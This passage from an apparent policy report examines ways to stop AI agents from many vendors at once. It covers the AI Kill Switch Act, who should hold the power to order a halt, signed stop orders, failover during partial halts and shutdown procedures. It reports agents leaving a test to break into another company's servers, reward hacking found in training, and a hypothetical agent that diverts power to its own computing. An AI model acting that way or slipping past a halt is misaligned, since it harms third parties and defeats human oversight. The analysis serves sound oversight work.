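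OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a structured test, so the same exclusion might have applied. The secretary could reasonably have argued that it stopped applying once the agents left the test environment and attacked another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But whether the bill covers the most serious agent incident on record should not be open to dispute. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends when a test affects outside systems.

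### What an order would miss in the purchasing agent

Suppose firms A and D both meet the bill's thresholds, and the secretary orders A to block firm B's program.

| Part of the agent | Would the order stop it? |
|---|---|
| Firm A's model | Yes, for requests that A can recognise as coming from B's program |
| Firm D's model | No, D would need an order of its own |
| Firm B's program | No, because the manufacturer runs it |
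| The manufacturer | No, because it uses the agent but does not offer AI to others |
| Company C's server | No, renting out a server does not meet the bill's conditions |
| Mail and payment accounts | No |
| An open-weight model on the manufacturer's own machines | No |

The agent would switch to firm D after a few failed requests to A. The secretary could send D an order too, but under the bill, orders go to "the covered entity at issue". If the incident had involved only A's model, D might object that no incident had occurred with its own technology. The secretary might answer that the fault lay in B's program and affected both models. The bill has no rule for a fault that moves from one provider to another.

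Some of these answers would change if the firms did more than one job. If B hosted its program as an online service and earned enough from it, the bill could cover B as the operator of a system that incorporates a large model. A cloud company that also sold access to its own models could meet the bill's conditions too. But Perez notes that none of the measures listed in the bill covers servers, chips or the power supply. The list is only illustrative, so the secretary could order other proportionate measures, but only from companies that meet the conditions.

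The damage threshold would also affect how soon the secretary could act. The purchasing agent in the earlier example made 40 payments an hour of just under €5,000 each, or about €200,000 an hour. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar and all the money is lost, one agent would take about three weeks to cause $100 million in damage, while a thousand agents with the same fault would take about half an hour. The secretary could act sooner by treating the unwanted purchases as a loss-of-control scenario, but would then have to argue that buying too many bolts counts as pursuing an unintended goal.

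### Other American proposals

California came close to adopting a wider shutdown law two years earlier. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and all copies or modified versions under their control. The bill also would have required some operators of large computing clusters, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not cover, to have a shutdown capability. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

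Several more proposals followed in 2026. Alongside H.R. 9917, Feldgoise and colleagues list two other bills that would require AI kill switches: S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Kean. They also include an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom announced on September 18, partly to advance the creation of such a switch. A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so a new shutdown duty for private developers would normally need legislation.

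Three further proposals in Congress would regulate powerful models more generally. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None had become law by December 4.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
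- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would give the regulator this blocking power without also setting binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties.

Evaluators inside a company might notice a problem before outsiders do. That could have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Requiring approval before release would not affect models already in use, and if a model were blocked, agent programs could switch to another.

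If Congress passed one of these proposals as well as the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could order an emergency stop, while Commerce would regulate the same models and decide which of them to block. Congress would need to settle which department leads when an incident involves both.

The table compares the main provisions that could lead to a halt. H.R. 9917 is the only one that is not yet law.

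| Law or bill | Who orders | Who must obey | Trigger | Time limit | Can it reach several vendors at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, article 26 (from December 2027) | Nobody outside; the deployer decides | Deployer | Reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk | None fixed | No |
| EU, article 79 | National authority | Operator of the AI system | A system that breaks the rules and presents a risk | At most 15 working days | No |
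| EU, article 93 | European Commission | Provider of a general-purpose model | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | None fixed | Only through separate requests |
| Korea, 2020 provision | Head of any central agency | Developers, service providers and users | Imminent harm to life or body | None fixed | Only through separate requests |
| Vietnam, AI law | Responsible state agency | Developers and providers | Serious incident | None fixed | No procedure for it |
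| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | Regulators | Service provider | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Regulators set a deadline for corrections | No |
| California, labelling law | The AI company, backed by the courts | Business that licensed the system | Loss of the labelling function | 96 hours to revoke the licence | No |
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Large AI companies | A listed incident has occurred | Company confirms as soon as practicable | Only through separate orders |

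None of these provisions sets out how to coordinate a halt at several companies. An authority could send several orders on the same day, but it would have to work out who should act first and how to check the combined result.

### A law that covers the other stop points

Perez proposes emergency legislation that would let the agency overseeing an AI system order cloud companies, model-hosting services and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity. The agency could act to prevent serious, imminent harm, whereas H.R. 9917 would require an incident first.

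An order would have to name the activity, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary. It would set the conditions for restarting and name who could certify that the company had met them. The affected companies could ask for a prompt review.

In the purchasing agent's case, such an order could require A and D to refuse requests from B's program, and require C to stop the servers running it. That would deal with the failover problem if the agency knew which companies were involved. The agency might still need the payment company's help, since payments already in progress could go through even after A, C and D had obeyed.

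Perez would also require a plan, agreed before an agent goes into service, that binds every company whose help would be needed to stop it. The plan would give responders a list of contacts so they wouldn't have to search several companies' records. The drawback is that every deployer would need an agreement with each outside company, unless those companies included emergency duties in their standard contracts. The plan would also go out of date when an agent got a new backup model.

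A company that receives a halt order needs a way to confirm that the order is genuine and that the sender has authority to issue it. Perez argues that this check, like the stop itself, should operate independently of the agent.

The law could also make some actions reversible for a time. A bank might hold certain transfers before making them final, or a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable. With a one-hour hold on the purchasing agent's payments, up to 40 payments worth about €200,000 could be cancelled when somebody noticed the fault. Perez would limit such delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, and would make exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

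## Who should hold the power to stop every vendor's agents?

Override authority is the power to order an agent halted against its owner's wishes. Nobody today holds this power over every vendor's agents. It could go to each developer for its own systems, or to one government agency for all of them. A rule agreed in advance could trigger a halt automatically when some measurement crossed a threshold. Companies could also act together through a voluntary coalition.

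| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Reach | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Seconds to minutes, if willing | Best, for its own models | Its own models only | Keeps a dangerous model running to protect sales |
| One agency | Minutes to days | Depends on what companies disclose | Companies under its jurisdiction | Halts a company that officials dislike |
| Advance rule | Seconds | Only what the rule measures | Everyone the rule binds | Somebody triggers it on purpose, or stays just below it |
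| Coalition | Days to weeks | Broad, because members pool what they know | Members only, but across borders | Members shut out a competitor |

Colgan and colleagues object that current US proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would stop it. The two questions are hard to separate, because whoever has the authority to stop a system can do little good or harm with that authority if they can't reach the right companies.

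### Leaving it to the developers

A developer can see what its own model is doing and can stop it without anyone's permission. But Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that developers lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Failover adds to those costs, because if firm A stops its model and firm D does not, A's customers move to D automatically.

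Developers do sometimes stop at their own expense. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back some of its Mythos Preview model's training in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. It had also frozen some of its training environments in April. Anthropic announced neither step at the time, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had acted soon enough. Both steps delayed development, which costs less than cutting off customers.

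Perez sees a general problem here, since the company that knows the most about a model also has the most to lose by stopping it. This is a reason to let somebody else overrule developers, but whoever gets that power will know less about the model than its developer does.

### One agency and the grounding of 2001

On September 11, 2001, one official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped almost all civil flying over the United States. At 9:42 a.m., the FAA's command center in Herndon, Virginia, learned from television news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Soon after, its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered all FAA facilities to tell every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

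The FAA's procedure for a hijacking was much slower. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* describes how a controller would tell a supervisor, who would pass the report up through management to headquarters in Washington. A hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command center for a military escort, and the center would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. Sliney could act faster because he already ran the system he was stopping. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an agency to consult two other departments before each order, which might make the process more like the hijack procedure.

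An AI agency would start from a much weaker position than the FAA. Air traffic controllers already had radio contact with the pilots and could track most of the planes on radar, whereas nobody has a list of running agents. A plane is also safe once it is on the ground, but an agent stopped halfway through a job may leave a payment pending or a database half changed.

The pilots who landed also wanted to obey the order. The hijackers of United 93, the one hijacked plane still flying at 9:42, ignored it. A general stop order to agents would likewise work best on those that least needed to be stopped. It could still help, because suspicious activity would be easier to find once the well-run agents had stopped, but it would disrupt every business that relied on them.

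Perez warns that a single authority over all the stop points would need a line of communication to each one, and would have to put the interventions in the right order and verify each of them. Dividing the task among several agencies would make this harder. The authority would also need its own way of learning about the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees and the right to publish, but only by contract.

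National borders also limit an agency's reach. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The full headline refers to systems created in the US, which a British switch might not be able to stop.

### An advance rule and the trading halts

All US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and close for the day if it reaches 20%. The index fell 7% on four days in March 2020, and each time trading stopped without anyone having to decide whether the fall was serious enough, and traders knew when the market would reopen.

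A similar rule for agents might require every payment company to hold an agent program's payments for 15 minutes if the program makes ten times its usual number. In the earlier example, a faulty purchasing agent made 40 payments an hour, each just under €5,000. A 15-minute hold would catch ten payments from each agent, or almost €50 million across a thousand faulty agents. If the alarm were false, the factories would get their bolts 15 minutes late.

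The difficulty is measurement. Everyone in the stock market can see the same index, which a computer recalculates within seconds from public prices. Agents have no such index, and each payment company sees only its own customers. An agent could also stay just below a known threshold, or an attacker could push a competitor's agents over it much more easily than they could fake a drop in the S&P 500.

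Badly chosen thresholds can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced trading halts triggered by market falls of 5% and 7%. It suspended them the same week, after they had closed the market early on two of the first four trading days.

Rosenfeld (2026) takes the idea much further in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, which calls for simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, that would automatically cut the power to the internet, and so to AI. He objects that other kill switches leave the choice to governments or the industry. With his breakers, nobody would be in a position to abuse the power to stop AI, but a false alarm could trigger a shutdown because no person would check it first.

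An automatic rule is probably most useful for a short, narrow pause that gives people time to decide what to do next.

### A coalition and the Conficker worm

The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm had no power to compel anyone, yet they kept its author from using millions of infected computers. The worm made each computer contact a new list of web addresses every day to look for instructions. The volunteers registered or blocked those addresses before the author could use them.

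The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes what happened next. Early versions of the worm generated 250 addresses a day. A version released in February 2009 was due to generate 50,000 a day from April 1, under the domain endings of more than 100 countries. The working group had less than three weeks to get the cooperation it needed, and it blocked a large share of the addresses.

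The group was less successful at cleaning the infected computers. Nearly a million had already switched to the new version despite its efforts, and millions still carried the older ones when the review was written. The favourable verdict comes largely from the group itself, since the review is based on interviews with 15 members. Nobody knows what the malware's author meant to do with the computers, so it is hard to say how much damage the group prevented.

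The coalition depended on one body with authority over part of the problem, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. According to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, ICANN waived its restrictions so that registrars could set the worm's addresses aside, and helped persuade Chinese and other foreign registrars to do the same. A US agency could not have ordered the foreign registrars to do this. ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) puts the containment period at nearly a year.

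Agents would be harder to stop than the worm. The worm's addresses came from a formula, so defenders could work out in advance what to block, but an agent can choose where to go next. Blocking the addresses also did no more than keep new instructions from reaching the computers. An agent that already has its instructions would carry on, and if it acted every two seconds, it could take about 900,000 actions in three weeks.

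The members' interests would differ too. No legitimate business wanted Conficker to keep running, but firm B's faulty program has paying customers, and some of B's competitors would belong to the coalition that blocked it.

The Rendon Group's recommendations would suit AI companies anyway. They include a formal decision process, a paid staff of two or three people, agreed rules for sharing data, and an official channel for warning the government, because personal contacts had not been good enough. Companies could set all of this up without waiting for a law.

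### The case against a central switch

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, October 2026) warns that lawmakers want AI kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. It also cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that fears like these could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before there is an emergency.

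The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June gives this argument some support. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

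David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, describes the order as a reluctant last resort. Rozenshtein finds its legal basis plausible but criticises it for having no standards behind it. Without a published standard to compare the order with, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether it was fair. The lack of a standard does not prove that officials were punishing the company.

Critics of central power also recall the "internet kill switch". In June 2010, Senator Joe Lieberman and two colleagues introduced a bill that would have given the president emergency powers over computer networks. IVN's *Internet kill switch would pose a clear and present danger* (2010) quotes Lieberman's argument that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the US needed the same ability. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, also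 backed giving the president the power to shut down the internet.

Berin Szoka, an analyst who opposed the bill, argues in TechFreedom's *Internet kill switch bill will return* that no definition of critical infrastructure, however tight, would prevent abuse "without meaningful judicial review". The bill died without a vote in either house, according to The Garrison Center's *Ten Years After Lieberman’s “Internet Kill Switch”*.

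Egypt's government showed what such a power could look like when it cut off the internet during the protests of January 2011. *Not Like an Egyptian* (2015) cites two accounts of how it happened. In one, somebody threw a breaker at a central exchange in Cairo. In the other, the government told internet providers one by one to disconnect. If the second account is right, a government can force a shutdown without a central switch by pressuring every company.

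Another objection is that the switch itself would attract attackers. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access system the following year. The article concedes that the Clipper Chip threatened secrecy, whereas an AI kill switch would threaten the availability of services. It also argues that foreign governments will not want to run American agents that Washington can turn off, and that the bill gives the US cybersecurity agency CISA too much discretion.

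### What supporters answer

Supporters reply that an emergency may involve several companies at once. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* imagines a regulator who learns of an imminent disaster and has to cut off several developers quickly, and points out that the government has no infrastructure for doing so. The campaign group, which has endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, also suggests an international version, in which a leader who detected a dangerous type of system could alert others to shut it down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) draws on the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, which would have been a felony if a person had done it.

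The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks, because model providers can already cut off a customer or withdraw a model. Anthropic did so in June without any new device. Requiring providers to keep that ability would give attackers little more to exploit. The new weak point would be the channel the government uses to send orders, because someone who could forge an order might stop many companies at once.

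Rejecting the bill would not remove the real worry about foreign customers, because the June order has already cut foreign users off from two American models under a law written for exports. Similarly, *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* recounts that after the 2010 debate, many policymakers assumed the president already had sweeping powers over the internet under a law written for radio networks. Officials without a suitable emergency power may stretch an old one that has fewer limits suited to the case.

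Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the government should have some power of this kind. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, Amodei proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### An order that limits itself

Perez's proposed emergency law would build such protection into each order. Suppose the agency learns that firm B's program is emptying its deployers' accounts. The agency would name B's program in its order to A, D and the cloud companies, so that other agents could keep working. It would give its reasons, such as reports from three payment companies, and specify what has to happen before the program can run again and who can certify it. For example, an independent tester might have to confirm that B has corrected the fault.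 The order might expire after 72 hours, though Perez does not fix a period. A deployer whose agent was working properly could ask for a prompt review.

To extend the order past 72 hours, the agency would have to show again that the halt was necessary. If it did nothing, the order would end, so an emergency measure couldn't stay in force for years by default. But the agency could keep renewing the order, so whoever reviewed it would need to look more closely each time.

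The advance plan binding every company involved could build on existing contracts. The EU's AI Act already requires suppliers of parts for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing on the technical help they will give, but only to help the finished system comply with the Act.

Perez also wants the agency to hear from more than the developer. Under the EU Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must report a serious incident first to the supplier and then to the authority. Perez would have the company report to both at the same time. If the company provided credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would get a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings.

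The agency would need its own plan for working without the systems it might stop. If its staff relied on firm A's model to sort incoming reports, ordering A to halt that model would slow their response to the same emergency.

### Checking that a stop order is genuine

Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who asks plausibly "can be commandeered as easily as halted", much like the agent that accepted a stranger as its owner after a change of display name. A digital signature would let a company check an order as follows:

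1. Before any emergency, the agency gives the company its public key and a list of the actions it is allowed to order.
2. In an emergency, the agency writes an order that names the activity, the action, the expiry time and a serial number, and signs it with its private key.
3. The company checks the signature. If anyone has changed a word, the check fails.
4. The company checks that the agency has authority for this particular action. If the law only allows suspension, an order to erase a customer's files is invalid even if the signature is genuine.
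5. The company checks that the order is still in force and that it has not seen the serial number before, so an attacker cannot reuse last month's order.
6. The company carries out the stop and sends back a signed receipt that states what it has stopped.

As Perez argues, the agent should have no part in handling a stop order, but it is easy to involve it by accident. The purchasing agent reads the manufacturer's mail, so a stop order sent to that mailbox would reach the agent before it reached a person.

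But if a thief stole the agency's key, or one official misused it, every company would accept the false order as genuine.

### Splitting the power to sign

The usual protection is to divide the signing power. Five custodians could each hold a share of the key, with three signatures needed for a valid order. The custodians might come from the agency, a court, a technical institute, a consumer body and an allied government. Petrie's design for chip licences uses the same idea. Slashdot describes a related proposal to require several parties to approve risky AI training, which divides the power to start the training rather than the power to stop it.

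Suppose each custodian can be reached in time with probability 0.9, and an attacker controls each one with probability 0.05. If p is the probability for one custodian, the chance that at least three of the five are available, or under the attacker's control, is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.9, this gives a 99.1% chance that a genuine order can go out. With p = 0.05, it gives a 0.12% chance that an attacker can issue a false one. The table compares this rule with others.

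| Signatures needed (of 5) | A genuine order can go out | An attacker can issue an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 23% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

If any one of the five custodians can act alone, an order is almost certain to go out in an emergency, but a false order also goes out nearly a quarter of the time. If all five must sign, one custodian who can't be reached can block the order. Requiring three signatures looks like a good compromise.

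These figures optimistically assume that the custodians are independent, meaning that if one becomes unreachable or is compromised by an attacker, the others are no more likely to be. If all five used the same signing software, one flaw could expose them all. Even a 1% chance of such a flaw would raise the risk of a false order from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If they shared a telephone network, an outage, perhaps caused by the emergency itself, could make all five unreachable. The custodians should therefore use different equipment and work in different places.

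The calculation also assumes that every custodian who answers agrees to sign. If each custodian who can be reached agrees only 80% of the time, a three-signature order goes out 86% of the time. Perez describes how hesitation can defeat even the simplest stop. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button that any of them could have used, and he died ten days later. Custodians would need to agree beforehand on what evidence is enough to sign, and to practise.

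Splitting the key works less well for a stop that depends on constant permission. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could shut down unless a message from the authorities arrived every minute. If three of the same five custodians had to approve each message, and their availability varied independently from minute to minute, they would miss about 12 of the 1,440 messages a day. Each miss would shut down healthy machines. In practice, computers would have to sign the messages automatically, and then an attacker would only need to control those computers.

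The number of signatures required could also depend on how much an order would stop and for how long. One custodian might be able to hold a single program's payments for 15 minutes, while a longer halt or a halt of a whole model would need three custodians to sign. An attacker who controlled one custodian could then cause a short delay but could not shut down a model provider.

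## What happens when only some agents stop?

A partial halt is an emergency stop that misses some of its targets. Most attempts to halt agents from many vendors would probably start as partial halts, because some of the companies involved will be slow to act, based abroad or unknown to the responders. The agents still running may be the more dangerous ones, and they may take over work from those that stopped. The stopped agents also leave behind orders, messages and scheduled tasks that other software will act on.

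### How stopped work moves to other providers

Suppose ten model providers each serve a tenth of all agents, and eight of them obey an order to stop. Without failover, 20% of the work would continue. If half of the stopped work moves to the other two providers, that adds another 40%, so 60% of the work continues.

The share of work still running is r + f(1 − r), where r is the share whose provider never stopped and f is the share of stopped work that moves to a new provider.

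The two providers' spare capacity limits how much extra work they can take on. To run 60% of the work, they would have to carry three times their normal load, and AI chips are too expensive for many companies to leave that much capacity idle. If each could carry only 50% more than usual, they could run 30% of the work between them. The table assumes that customers try to move half of the stopped work to a new provider.

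| Providers that stop (of 10) | Work still running, unlimited capacity | Work still running, 50% spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 8 | 60% | 30% |
| 9 | 55% | 15% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

If the providers still running have unlimited capacity, persuading the ninth of ten to stop only reduces the running work from 60% to 55%, and persuading the tenth removes the rest. A single provider that keeps running can therefore undo much of the halt, and it gains the other providers' customers.

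A shortage of capacity may stop the wrong agents. If providers answer requests in the order they arrive, a faulty agent that retries every two seconds will get through more often than a hospital system that retries once a minute.

To move, an agent also needs an account with a provider that is still running. If half the agents had one backup provider each, spread evenly over the other nine, only two in nine of the agents that had a backup and whose main provider had stopped could switch. About 9% of the work would move, leaving 29% running. The 60% figure applies to customers who can reach any provider, for example through a routing service that has accounts with all of them.

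The remaining providers could prevent most failover by limiting each customer to its usual volume for a few hours. Existing customers would keep their service, but the providers would refuse agents arriving from elsewhere. They would also turn away a hospital that had lost its own provider, unless they had agreed on exceptions beforehand.

### How many businesses have a backup

There are few reliable figures on how many agents have a backup from another vendor. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) states that many organisations have not diversified their AI suppliers, but Equinix sells data-centre space and has a commercial interest in persuading them to diversify. The paper adds that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies to financial firms, may legally require some companies to use more than one vendor.

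The food-delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could switch away from most of them almost immediately. Replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. A company may therefore be able to replace most of its agents quickly, but not the one it depends on most.

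The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June tested customers' backups without warning. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and the coding tool GitHub Copilot lost Fable 5 at the same time, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). Running sessions began to fail, while new requests quietly fell back to another model. Anthropic left its other models available, so customers could often switch models without changing vendors. The episode shows that automatic fallback works, but not how many customers could have switched to another vendor.

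It also made businesses think harder about backups. Experts quoted in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* called being able to replace an AI system crucial for staying in business, and the consultancy Bain gave similar advice in *Resilience by Design* (2026). After the AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July, the research firm Gartner urged companies to adopt a "don't-trust-the-vendor" design. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* recommends that they be able to switch models or fall back to an open model on their own servers.

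This is sound advice for a single business. But if thousands of businesses follow it, a bill meant to make AI easier to stop will have given them a reason to make their agents harder to stop. An open-weight backup is the hardest case because once the purchasing agent has switched to a model on the manufacturer's own machines, neither firm A nor firm D receives any more requests from it.

The same design could also make an agent easier for its owner to stop. Gartner wants companies to route their requests through a proxy, where an owner could block every model at once, as MuleSoft's gateway allows. To use those proxies, a government would have to send its order to thousands of owners instead of ten providers.

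### Agents that an order would miss

If the US government used the AI Kill Switch Act to order every company the bill covers to stop serving firm B's faulty program, several groups of agents would keep running.

| What the agent runs on | Why the order misses it | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model on the deployer's own servers | No model provider handles its requests | The deployer |
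| An open-weight model on a rented server | No model provider handles its requests, and the customer may have given a false name | The cloud company, once it finds the server |
| An open-weight model inside another firm's product | The deployer may not know which model it is using | The product's maker, if it runs the model |
| A foreign provider's model | The provider may ignore a US order | The provider or its own government |
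| A small American provider's model | The provider earns less than the bill's threshold | The provider, if it agrees |

Some large companies already run Chinese open-weight models on their own servers. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen on machines in the United States. IANS reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and has paid none, so Alibaba has no way to stop those models, though Airbnb could switch them off itself.

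Other uses of a model are harder to find. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. If somebody discovered a dangerous fault in Moonshot's model, responders with a list of Moonshot's customers would miss everyone who used the model through Cursor.

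These examples come from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The report finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. Most of its detailed evidence on adoption comes from three companies, so it doesn't show how common such use is. The two committees' Republican chairmen also want the country to build American alternatives. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" that would name the models inside a product. Such a list would help responders wherever a model came from.

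A criminal's agent would not be on any such list. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committee estimates that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An order to American model providers would not affect an attacker who used such a model.

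Each halt may also reduce the number of agents the next one can stop. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that seeing Washington cut off leading models gives countries a strong incentive to build their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers.

### The US and China incident channel

A US order cannot reliably stop a provider in China, so a halt covering both countries would need their governments to cooperate. The two governments have agreed to create a way to warn each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

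The agreement followed within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". In both, the governments promise a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The U.S.-China AI incident channel was still being planned on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions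 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Because that agreement concerns military decisions, it would not help anyone stop a commercial agent.

If firm D were Chinese, an American official could use the channel to warn Beijing about firm B's program. China's regulators have some power to order AI services suspended, so they might be able to act on the warning. The message would have to explain how to recognise the program and include evidence of the fault. Beijing might still suspect an attempt to harm a Chinese competitor, especially if American providers had not yet stopped. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency. Routinely exchanging minor warnings would at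 least show each side whether the other answers.

### When defenders stop and attackers do not

A halt is most likely to stop agents whose owners obey the law. Suppose attackers and defenders each have 100 agents of equal ability, and a halt stops 90 of the defenders' agents but only 10 of the attackers'. The attackers would then have 90 agents left and the defenders would have 10.

Security companies raised this objection in June. Earlier that month, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, many of which used it to find software flaws before attackers did. Two days after the withdrawal, more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away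 from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that blunt restrictions could push people towards less transparent workarounds.

Many of the signatories worked for companies that wanted access to the models, and they warned of a risk rather than reporting successful attacks. But the imbalance has probably grown since June. In September, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An attacker with a copy of Zhipu's model could keep using it during any halt of American models.

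Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did in July when commercial models refused to analyse its logs. A security team that keeps such a model ready could continue some of its work during a halt. Relying on this backup means accepting that a halt will never reach open-weight models, whoever uses them.

An order could also exempt defenders by name. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of organisations two weeks after the June order, so an exemption was possible but came late. Officials could draw up the list in advance and decide how to check that each organisation used its access only for defence. If an exempt organisation's agents were faulty, officials would need to revoke its exemption quickly.

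Essential services can also be hurt more by a partial halt than the people causing the emergency are. CXM (2026) reports that after the June withdrawal, the British MP Alistair Carns wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model and no longer could. A hospital that loses a pilot can return to its normal system, but one that has replaced that system with an agent may have no fallback, particularly if it could not afford a second provider. Large companies with several backups would then keep working while a small hospital stopped.

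In a scenario from Perez, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover. A bloom of bacteria showed how serious this could be in September 2026, when it closed most of Israel's desalination capacity. Responders would need to know how to restart the water supply as well as how to stop the agent.

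### Work that outlives the agent

Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes what a complete stop requires in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026). Lu writes about tests of AI systems, where one organisation controls the whole environment. In outline, the shutdown works like this:

1. Before any emergency, the environment keeps a record of the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and of the permissions involved. The agents cannot change this record.
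2. When someone or something triggers the stop, a shutdown controller uses the record to find all the related work.
3. It disables any task that would start if the agent fell silent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over.
4. It stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, switches off schedules and revokes access.
5. It disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. It may also have to stop other programs that have already acted on them.
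6. A separate verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.
7. People review the findings, the settings and any saved information before they allow a restart.

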